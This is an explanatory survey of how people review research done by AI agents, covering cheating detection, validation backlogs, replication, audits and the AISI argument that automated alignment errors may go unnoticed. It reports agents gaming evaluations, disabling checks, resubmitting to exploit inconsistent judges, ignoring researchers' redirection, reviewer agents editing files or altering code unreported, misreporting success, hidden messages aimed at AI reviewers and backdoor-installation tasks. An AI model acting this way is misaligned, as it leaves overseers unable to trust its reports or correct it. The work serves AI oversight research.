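*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system that trains machine-learning models with a Claude Sonnet researcher and two helpers that run on the stronger Claude Opus. A "code fixer" repairs each script before it runs, and a critic suggests a new direction when progress stalls. Using the critic only then saves money, but it means the critic won't examine a suspiciously good score. The agents can't edit the scoring program, but an unrecorded repair by the code fixer could still cause harness drift.

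A research agent can also learn to satisfy a critic that gives it repeated feedback, as the agents in the shadow evaluation did when they answered objections by adding caveats. If a team uses a live critic, a reviewer that took no part in the project should therefore check the final result.

### Searching transcripts for cheating

Transcripts are too long for people to read in bulk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the government, analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from recent tests and estimates that each is equivalent to dozens of pages.

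Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works in practice. In one example CAISI published, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made a built-in check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

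In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three models each receive an agent's transcript and score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with the relevant message numbers and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counts a case if the average confidence is at least 5.

On two of the tests, one for coding and one for hacking puzzles, cheating led to a successful solution in about 0.3% of runs. On a third, which asked agents to exploit known security flaws, it did so in 4.8% of runs. These are minimum figures, and failed attempts were much more common. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be different now.

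When cheating is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the tool is accurate. Suppose 3 of 1,000 transcripts contain successful cheating and the rest contain no cheating. A tool that catches all three but also flags 1% of the rest will flag about 13 transcripts, about 10 of them wrongly. CAISI had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported.

CAISI started with automated reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see the cases a more selective reviewer missed. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the reviewers became much more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. An interpretability project usually has no known solution, so the reviewer would need the approved plan and pass mark instead.

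Transcripts can also reveal unintentional errors in the test itself. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which agents act as airline customer service staff. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially ones where better agents did worse. They then gave language models the full transcript and the official answer, without the grade, and asked whether the agent should have passed. After checking the results by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

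Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents had averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which made up half the test, so removing them would have nearly doubled the score even if nothing had been wrong with them. The hand-checking of each task is therefore better evidence of the faults than the higher score is.

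Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that transcript analysis relies on language models that need checking themselves. They answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and cheaper than running more tests. They also recommend comparing the model's labels with human ones on transcripts that were not used to develop the model's instructions. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives evaluators a longer guide to building such tools, starting with deciding what question the analysis should answer.

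A well-organised record makes the reviewer's job easier. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) saves the code, the results and the reasons for each step of a project at regular checkpoints, so that "audit agents" can trace a claim back to the analysis behind it. The auditor had an F1 score of 96.5% when tested on errors the team had planted in the claims. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but the auditors also found a real problem. A research agent had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team identified the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, removed the access and reran the affected work.

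### How the reviewers themselves go wrong

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files so that it could pass the project, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then set strict file permissions and tracked changes with version control. Even so, when MechEvalAgent was told to copy code exactly and run it, it sometimes ran only some of the functions or altered the copy without reporting it. A reviewer that does this is no longer testing the original experiment, so the code it runs should go through the same hash check as the research agent's code.

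MechEvalAgent also tended to pass ambiguous items. Bai and colleagues describe Claude Code as reluctant to give negative feedback and sometimes inclined to play down unfavourable evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites audits that found AI-written reviews too generous. But the versions of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run code marked too many items as failed, so the direction of a reviewer's bias can depend on the evidence it has. A pass-or-fail checklist forces the reviewer to guess, so adding a third option, such as "can't tell", might reduce both errors.

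The material under review can also contain messages meant to manipulate the reviewer. Luo and colleagues point to human researchers who hid such messages in their papers to get better reviews from AI systems, and warn that research agents could do the same. A reviewer can also miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the transcript.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a person should look more closely at an item when MechEvalAgent's three runs give different verdicts on it.

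## What human reviewers should check and how much they can cover

The human experts who checked projects for Bai and colleagues averaged 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, a team whose agents produce 50 results a week needs 110 hours of review each week, enough work for nearly three full-time reviewers. Projects by human researchers often took the experts more than 3.35 hours each, and 50 of those would take over 167 hours.

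These times include repeating the experiment and trying it on new examples, and an automated reviewer can do much of that work. But agents can produce far more than 50 results a week. At Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, a group of four to six agents typically submits a couple of hundred findings in about 16 hours. Many are smaller than a full project, but at 2.2 hours each, 200 findings would take one person 11 weeks to review.

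In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Chenhao Tan argued that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) collects similar complaints from programmers. One says that code arrives 10 to 25 times faster while review capacity doesn't keep up. Another feels more drained after a few hours of reading AI-written code than after writing code for twice as long.

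### Validation debt

Goodfire calls the backlog of unreviewed work "validation debt" and distinguishes two kinds. Agents that build software create "deep" debt, because people who don't understand the code can't change it without using agents again. Agents that run experiments create only "shallow" debt, because researchers can work on related questions before anyone reviews the results.

That is true only until someone uses the results. Goodfire also writes that researchers often launch a batch of parallel follow-ups right after a successful first experiment. If a bug caused the first success, every follow-up starts from the same mistake.

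Agents can build on unreviewed results even faster. DiscoveryAgent, a system by Queen and colleagues, merges each round's findings into a written memory that its agents read at the start of the next round. A mistake in one round can therefore affect every later one, as happened when leaked test data forced the team to rerun part of a project.

Suppose 10% of unreviewed results are wrong, and a conclusion depends on five of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A team can reduce this risk by recording which earlier results each experiment relies on and reviewing the most used results first.

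### Four points for review

A reviewer who sees only the final report can't save any of the time and computing that went into it, so it is better to spread the review over four points in the process.

| When | What the reviewer opens | What the reviewer asks | What the reviewer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Question, plan and pass mark | Could this experiment answer the question? Would anyone act differently on the answer? | The run |
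| At the first result | First plot, raw numbers and controls | Does the baseline behave as expected? Is the result too good? | Follow-up experiments |
| Before accepting the report | Each claim, the run behind it and the automated reviewer's findings | Does the evidence cover the whole claim? What is missing? | The claim or its wording |
| Before anyone reuses the finding | Original records and an independent replication | Does the finding hold for the new purpose? | The reuse |

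The first two reviews, of the plan and the first result, can be short. A plan fits on a page, and the reviewer can approve the pass mark before the team locks the evaluation code. In the second review, the reviewer mainly looks for signs of a bug, such as a probe with 100% accuracy.

The third review takes longest, but software can shorten it. *Beyond fabrication* recommends asking which run produced each number in a report. Its checker approves the numbers it can trace and sends the rest to a person. If the agent has filled in a claim-to-evidence table, the reviewer can start with the weakest entries.

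Suppose a team produces 50 results a week and has one full-time reviewer. Spending ten minutes on each plan and another ten on each first result takes almost 17 of the reviewer's 40 hours. The other 23 hours are enough for ten full reviews, which should cover findings that someone is about to reuse, plus a few chosen at random.

### How well agents judge their own plans

The team could skip the first review if agents were good at choosing their own experiments. In October, Kanke (2026) tested whether they are in *rTaste*, using six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of several copies.

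Every proposal had to specify a statistic and a pass mark. The agent then forecast whether each result would pass and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Separate agents ran all five, including the lowest-ranked, and three models audited the results.

Of the 415 proposals, 194 (47%) counted as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The agents were worse at choosing among their proposals. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well, and in 47% of cases it was also the agent's first choice.

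Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, for which lower is better:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability of passing, and *o* is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment passes and 0.64 if it fails. The agents scored 0.192, which is better than the 0.240 from always predicting the other papers' average pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals did about as well, so the agents' own reading and searching hadn't measurably improved their forecasts.

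The pass marks could also mislead. Four proposals tested whether a model's own errors harm it more than random errors of the same size. The models that reviewed the results judged that all four supported the idea. The pass mark was 5 percentage points in three of the proposals, which passed, and 8 in the fourth, which failed. Among all the sound experiments, half of those that missed their mark were still informative, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and 20% of those that passed were inconclusive.

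No people took part in the study. Models supplied all the labels, and two of the three auditors were also among the models tested. The agents knew that every experiment would run regardless of rank, so they may not have ranked them carefully. Still, the study does not show that a team can leave the choice of experiments to the agent, so a person should read all five proposals rather than just the top one.

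The *rTaste* reviewers had to answer two questions that would also work well before an interpretability run. The first was who would do or believe something different given a clear answer, and the second was whether the experiment, as designed, could answer its question. Suppose an agent plans to switch off head 9.9 in GPT-2 and conclude that the model doesn't use it if the score hardly drops. That experiment can't show whether GPT-2 uses the head, because other heads can take over the copying when it is off.

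### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026, Arcadia Impact's alignment team analysed three research projects that its agents carried out largely on their own. The agents are Claude models that compete on a leaderboard. They submit findings as pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code project), can read each other's submissions, and get scores from a hidden evaluation. Because they see these scores, the evaluation serves as validation data rather than a held-out test.

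The team also uses "check-ins". It copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would act differently without the competition. Another model then rates from 0 to 100 how closely the agent's goal and behaviour match what the researchers wanted.

In the first project, the agents had to teach a model made-up associations between items, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one, while keeping the model coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work.

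The check-ins revealed some cheating. One agent abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. Another dismissed the public score as uninformative and optimised the hidden one directly. A third decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. The researcher had missed this cheating, though it didn't spoil the overall result. The team suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for what they expect to find.

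In the second project, the agents had to install a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. The backdoor had to survive further training and not make the model less capable. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they designed harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. The team considers this its most successful run by far.

It was also difficult to check because the agents' language became harder and harder to understand. One late submission included the claim that it "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A reviewer who starts at the end of such a project first has to learn its private vocabulary.

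The third project went badly. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community, and language models judged the drafts. The agents soon worked out that the judges were inconsistent, giving the same text 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. They began resubmitting the same post, and after about 150 submissions its content had barely changed.

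The researchers intervened three times, and each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The researchers first asked the agents to try new things, and the agents reworded a little more. They then changed how the score was calculated, and the agents worked out the new formula. Finally, they supplied a draft written by a person, which the agents submitted and saw score poorly. The agents' original instructions were to maximise the score, and these apparently outweighed the later requests.

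The team then repeated the second and third projects. In the second, the agents again noticed that the score had reached its limit and built harder tests. For the third, the team switched from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, changed the number of agents, and let them work for 16 hours instead of 6 without intervening. The agents again resubmitted identical posts. Both groups of agents chose the same main evidence, the share of changes Claude had written for a popular AI testing program, although nobody had suggested it.

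The researcher was also wrong to dismiss the repeat of the third project entirely, because the check-ins found some periods of real work. One agent restarted with an empty memory, stopped resubmitting, and began collecting and analysing forum posts. It went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

Three projects are too few to estimate how often any of this happens, and fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged bad behaviour in the third. The check-ins depend on honest answers, and asking about the competition may itself prompt an agent to mention it. The submissions are stronger evidence. A reviewer who opened the first 20 or so in the third project would probably have noticed that they were nearly identical. The reviewer would also have needed the power to halt the run, because asking the agents to change course didn't work.

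### What people notice

In the MechEvalAgent study, the 20 faults that only the human experts found mostly concerned interpretation and scope. Bai and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI reviewers were a tenth as likely as people to comment on novelty, though that research used GPT-4.

Human experts are also better at deciding which problems matter most. In the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers listed the most serious objections, such as hand-picked examples, among many minor ones, and the research agents treated all the objections alike. A person can save an agent days of work by identifying the one objection that would be fatal to the paper.

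Subject knowledge also helps reviewers. The biologist who worked with DiscoveryAgent often had to edit its early hypotheses heavily before they addressed a meaningful biological question. In one round, the agent grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related. The code worked as intended, but the families made no biological sense. An audit found the mistake only after the project had ended. An interpretability agent could make a similar mistake by grouping SAE features whose labels happen to share a word.

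Reviewers should also check whether a report leaves anything out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms or test people, who may miss omissions too. A checklist of what a report should contain would probably help reviewers notice what is missing.

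Tan points out that human reviewers disagree about what it takes for a finding to "generalise". The word could mean that the method works on other tasks, that the same thing happens in other models, or that the broader idea holds in similar contexts. If the plan states which of these the agent is testing, the reviewers won't have to settle the question afterwards.

### Why reviewers trust too much

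Human review is far from reliable even when people wrote the work. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of deliberately inserted errors, and training the reviewers helped little. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

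Work by AI agents is harder to judge because it tends to look finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't detect. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed defects that the checks didn't detect, even though many felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

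A flawed interpretability report usually resembles the silent defect, since the code runs and the plots look normal.

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well before. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

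*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other shortcuts. People take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. The programmers' shortcuts are risky with research agents, whose code often departs from the plan and can run without errors while measuring the wrong thing.

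Telling reviewers that an AI did the work may not help much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) planted faults in code that people had written before AI coding tools were common, and labelled some parts as the output of a fictional AI tool. Eye tracking showed that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it more closely.

A clearer display may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read an agent's record step by step. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made them faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

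Queen and colleagues had more success when they gave reviewers an agent that could search the project's records. They inserted errors into a paper by DiscoveryAgent and gave eight people an hour each to find them.

| | Paper and code | Paper, code, records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
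| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The other 19 reports in the second group may have been false alarms or real errors that nobody had planted. The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper.

There is less evidence on time pressure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that its main source on this is from pathology, not software review. In that 2024 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images. In 7% of cases, they dropped a correct estimate after wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

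The fault rate reviewers expect may matter as much as the time they have. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so people may behave differently. But the result fits what the interviewees said about checking less after repeated success, and it gives teams a reason to measure their own fault rate and tell their reviewers what it is.

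### Repeats and replications

Goodfire counts it as replication when several agents reach the same conclusion. The repeats at Arcadia Impact suggest that such agreement can be weak evidence, since the second group of agents made the same mistake as the first. In *rTaste*, eight single agents and teams were built on the four larger models, which come from two companies. For one of the papers, all eight wrote down the same experiment first.

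Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being right, and any repeat of the experiment would confirm a correct finding 90% of the time. If an independent replication would confirm a wrong finding 10% of the time, a confirmation raises the chance that the finding is right to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the same agent reruns the experiment and would repeat its mistake 80% of the time, a confirmation raises that chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

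Running the same code again is an even weaker check. In *rTaste*, a second run gave the same pass-or-fail result as the first in 403 of 407 cases, but the auditors judged 43 of the 412 completed experiments unsound.

An independent replication should keep the question, the model under study and the pass mark, and change as much of the rest as possible.

| Change | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New random seeds | A lucky run |
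| New test sentences | A finding that holds only for the original examples |
| New code, written from the plan | Bugs and unreported shortcuts |
| Another method, such as ablation instead of patching | An effect that the method itself created |
| An agent from another developer | Mistakes typical of one family of models |

An agent replicating a finding shouldn't see the original conclusion. If the replication fails, the team can undo the changes to the original experiment one at a time to find out which one mattered. Trying a different model tests whether the finding generalizes, and a failure there doesn't refute the finding for the original model.

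Using a new agent to replicate an experiment doesn't guarantee that the replication is independent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their tasks with another company's model and scaffold, nearly all the same failures recurred. So a person should check the design of a replication as well as its result.

### Random audits and planted faults

A team that can't review all of its agents' work can estimate how much of it is faulty by reviewing a random sample. Someone other than the agents has to draw the sample, and only after the agents have submitted their work.

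A clean sample proves less than one might expect. If a share *p* of all results is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in *n* random results is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest fault rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For larger samples, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Results reviewed, no faults found | Highest plausible fault rate | Time at 2.2 hours each |
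|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 22 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 66 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 220 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 660 hours |

If the reviewer finds three faults in 30 results instead, the true rate is probably between 2% and 27%. A small team therefore can't show within a week or two that its agents rarely make mistakes, but it can combine its audits over several months. It has to restart the count when it changes the agents' model or scaffold, because the old fault rate may no longer apply.

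The figures in the table also hold only if reviewers notice every fault. If they notice only one in three, as in the peer-review trials, finding no faults in a sample of 30 is compatible with a fault rate of 29%.

A team can estimate how many faults its reviewers notice by planting some. It inserts one known fault into a copy of each finished project, then mixes the copies with unaltered projects to count false alarms too. Kanke tested the *rTaste* auditors this way, and they flagged 8 of 10 faulty copies and none of the 10 originals. With only ten faulty copies, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

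To plant a fault in a circuit experiment, someone could cut the number of sentences from 200 to 20, swap the labels of two heads, report one subtask's score as the overall average, or delete a control. Given Litvak's result, at least some of the faults should be omissions. The team also needs a list of every planted fault so that it can keep altered results out of later work.

*Counting the Bandages* warns that planted faults can make reviewers look better than they are, presumably because natural faults are often subtler. It also mentions that people miss targets in visual searches more often when the targets are rare. Planting faults regularly may therefore help keep reviewers alert, as well as measuring how good they are.

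### One finding from start to finish

The following example starts from the multilingual neuron whose reported effect of +0.13 came from translation alone. The rest is invented.

Suppose an agent proposes to study how a model handles instructions in several languages. The reviewer sends the plan back because it makes no claim that a result could disprove. The agent returns with the hypothesis that one neuron helps the model follow instructions in other languages when translating, summarising, answering questions and doing arithmetic. It will measure the neuron's effect by switching the neuron off and recording how far the model's score drops. The reviewer approves a pass mark of 0.05 for the average drop across the four subtasks, with random neurons as a control. The review takes 15 minutes.

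The next day, the agent reports an effect of 0.13 and asks to launch twelve follow-up experiments. The reviewer sees in the results table that only the translation subtask has run, and puts the follow-ups on hold. The other three subtasks later give effects of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.00, so the average is 0.03 and the hypothesis fails.

The agent then suggests that the neuron helps only with translation. This is reasonable, but the agent based it on these results, so the reviewer asks for a test on 200 new prompts. On those prompts, the effect is 0.11, compared with 0.01 for random neurons.

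The agent writes a report called "A neuron for translation". An automated reviewer reruns the code and finds nothing wrong. The human reviewer reads 20 of the prompts and notices that all of them contain a word for "translate" in some language. The reviewer asks for prompts that request a translation without using the word, such as "How would a French speaker say this?" The effect falls to 0.02 on these prompts. The team accepts the report after the agent changes its claim to say that the neuron matters when the prompt contains a word for "translate". This review takes an hour and a half.

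Three months later, another team wants to use the neuron to detect translation requests in a newer version of the model. The reviewer asks for an independent replication on both versions. An agent from another developer gets the claim and the pass mark, but not the original code or report. It writes its own prompts and patches the neuron instead of switching it off. The effect is 0.09 in the old version and 0.01 in the new one. The reviewer turns down the team's request and notes on the original finding that it applies only to the old version.

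## When automated findings can support a conclusion about alignment

If the reviewer had let the second team reuse the translation neuron, the worst result would have been a poor detector of translation requests. Companies make a similar decision when they use interpretability to judge whether a model is safe to release, and a mistake there could do far more harm.

An alignment conclusion is a claim about whether a model has, lacks or hides unsafe goals or behaviour, and it is used to make a decision about that model. Suppose an agent finds a feature that is active when a model lies. Turning the feature up raises the share of false answers from 5% to 60%, while turning up random features has no effect. The feature then stays inactive through 1,000 safety tests, and the agent reports that the model is honest and safe to deploy.

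The steering experiment shows that this feature can make the model lie, but the agent's conclusion depends on the model not lying without it. The model might lie in other ways that the SAE didn't pick up. A feature can also respond very selectively to a concept and still have little influence on the output, as often happened in SAEScientist-Bench. Even an honest model can be unsafe for other reasons.

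### What the conclusion assumes

Going from "this feature affects this output" to "this model is safe to deploy" adds three assumptions.

The finding has to hold on the deployed model. Developers often keep training a model while other people study it, and a feature that an agent found in March may do something different in the version the company releases in May. A team can check this by repeating the experiment on the final weights, which takes little work once the code exists.

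The tests have to cover the situations in which the model will be used. A thousand short questions reveal little about how a model will behave when it works for days with access to email and company servers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models pose little danger, but acknowledges that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, and may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

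The result would also have to have come out differently if the model were unsafe. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds of safety after the test = odds before × P(result | safe) / P(result | unsafe)

Suppose the lying feature stays inactive in 95% of safe models. If it also stays inactive in 90% of unsafe models, perhaps because they detect the tests and behave well, then an inactive feature is only about 1.06 times as likely in a safe model as in an unsafe one (0.95/0.90), and finding one is almost no evidence of safety. If it stays inactive in only 19% of unsafe models, an inactive feature is 5 times as likely in a safe model.

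Researchers can estimate the figure for unsafe models by training some models, called model organisms, to be deceptive. If they train 20 and the test catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so the ratio could be as low as 7. Even this estimate assumes that deliberately created faults resemble accidental ones, which nobody can check directly.

### The argument that errors will go unnoticed

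In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could lead a company to deploy an unsafe model even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps to align the next. This work produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't pursuing a hidden goal. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps to assess its successor.

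Bowkis and colleagues start from the claim that some alignment tasks are hard to supervise. People can easily tell whether code runs or whether a picture contains a bus, but on other tasks their judgement is systematically wrong. The paper puts two alignment research tasks in this second group. One is deciding what can be inferred from a stand-in measurement, such as an honesty test or a probe, about how a model will behave once deployed. The other is combining many uncertain results into one assessment.

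There is good evidence that agents are weak at this kind of judgement, including the two rejected papers in the shadow evaluation. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) also saw the model choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. But METR's staff noticed, so the case doesn't show that people can't supervise such tasks.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that errors on these tasks will go undetected. If people misjudge an answer, training an agent on their feedback teaches it the same mistake. Most sciences eventually correct their errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", an idea the field dropped after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have that much time, because people could rely on an overoptimistic assessment and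 deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Human researchers make such errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research are likely to be harder to find.

1. Optimisation pressure. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to overlook.
2. Alien mistakes. Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers don't know to look for them. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would tell the model under study that it was being tested.
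3. More correlated research. Agents share weights, training methods and data, so they are more likely than separate human researchers to make the same mistake.
4. Research volume. A safety assessment may draw on far more studies than people could produce, which makes hidden connections between them harder to spot.
5. Arguments that people can't evaluate. A method for aligning a system much smarter than humans may rely on concepts that humans can't follow.

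Some of these reasons have more evidence behind them than others. Volume is already a problem because reviews take hours. Correlated errors are also a problem already, since repeated runs and panels of different models often make the same mistakes. DiscoveryAgent grouped genes by the first letters of their names, which looks like an alien mistake. There is no clear case yet of a sound alignment argument that people couldn't follow.

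Bowkis and colleagues also cite high rates of bad behaviour in current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as agents take on harder tasks.

Training agents on reviewers' feedback can lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, even when the agents make fewer errors overall. Suppose agents make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 and miss 26. The developers then train the agents on this feedback until only 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. Reviewers now catch 9 and miss 17, so they catch 35% of the errors instead of 74%. A team that looked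 only at the number of errors caught would think its agents had become eight times as reliable, when the number of missed errors had fallen by about a third.

### Ten findings that count as one

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how language models behave, and the theory is wrong, they can all be wrong for the same reason. An assessment that combines them as if they were independent will be overconfident, even if no single paper overstates its result.

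Suppose a team starts with even odds that a model is safe, and each of ten findings doubles the odds. If the findings are independent, the odds rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But suppose all ten use the same flawed experimental harness, and the flaw makes each run repeat the first result. The team then has one finding, the odds are 2 to 1, and the chance that the model is unsafe is 33%. (If the flaw makes every model pass, the findings are worth nothing and the odds stay even.)

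In practice, a team won't know whether its harness is flawed. Suppose a safe model always passes each test and an unsafe one passes half the time, which again doubles the odds. Let *q* be the probability that the harness has a flaw that lets every model pass. After *n* passes,

odds of safety = 1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5^*n*)

The table shows the result for ten findings.

| Source of the ten findings | Odds of safety | Chance the model is unsafe |
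|---|---|---|
| Ten independent experiments | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| One harness, 1% chance of the flaw | 91 to 1 | 1.1% |
| Two independent harnesses, 10% chance of the flaw in each, five findings from each | 61 to 1 | 1.6% |
| One harness, 10% chance of the flaw | 10 to 1 | 9% |
| One result repeated ten times | 2 to 1 | 33% |

Findings from a single harness can't raise the odds above 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of the flaw. If that chance is 10%, the limit is 10 to 1. Ten findings almost reach it, so another thousand would add almost nothing. Moving five of the ten to a second harness raises the odds sixfold. Agents make it easy to produce more findings, but a team gains more by having them build a second harness from scratch.

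Anthropic's Risk Report has to combine evidence in this way. It rates severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment in its models as "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It rates the danger as "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two. The combined rating is stronger than any of the four, which is justified only to the extent that they could fail independently. If models can recognise tests and behave well in them, both the alignment tests and the record of earlier models will look too good, which the report acknowledges as a limitation. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, but this provides little independent checking of a Claude model.

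Engineers can map how claims depend on one another with Bayesian belief networks, which Bowkis and colleagues mention. These are diagrams that give a probability for each link between claims. But people can only draw the links they know about, and new ones can appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. A team could base its assessment on a few key papers instead, but if an agent chooses them, the team has to trust the agent's choice.

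### Proposed remedies

Bowkis and colleagues don't think clearer displays or better training for reviewers will be enough, because human judgement has limits. They see two ways to make agents reliable at tasks that people can't grade well.

The first approach is generalisation, which means training an agent on an easier task and hoping the skill carries over to a harder one. For example, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it gets better at designing tests that reveal dishonesty. Models are already fairly good at predicting the results of experiments. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent only learns to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't tell whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge performance on the harder task or have a reliable theory of when skills transfer.

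The other approach, scalable oversight, breaks a hard judgement into parts that people can check. In one version, debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person judges only the point that decides the dispute. Breaking up the judgement helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Some parts will still be hard, such as judging how far results from a deliberately flawed model apply to the next real one. Existing methods also assume that the parts combine by simple logic, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

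Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on problems with known answers, such as finished research that is newer than the agent's training data. The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues came close to this. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team of agents hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. A third proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer correlations to model. There are no results yet to show that these proposals work.

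### Whether alignment research is unusually hard to check

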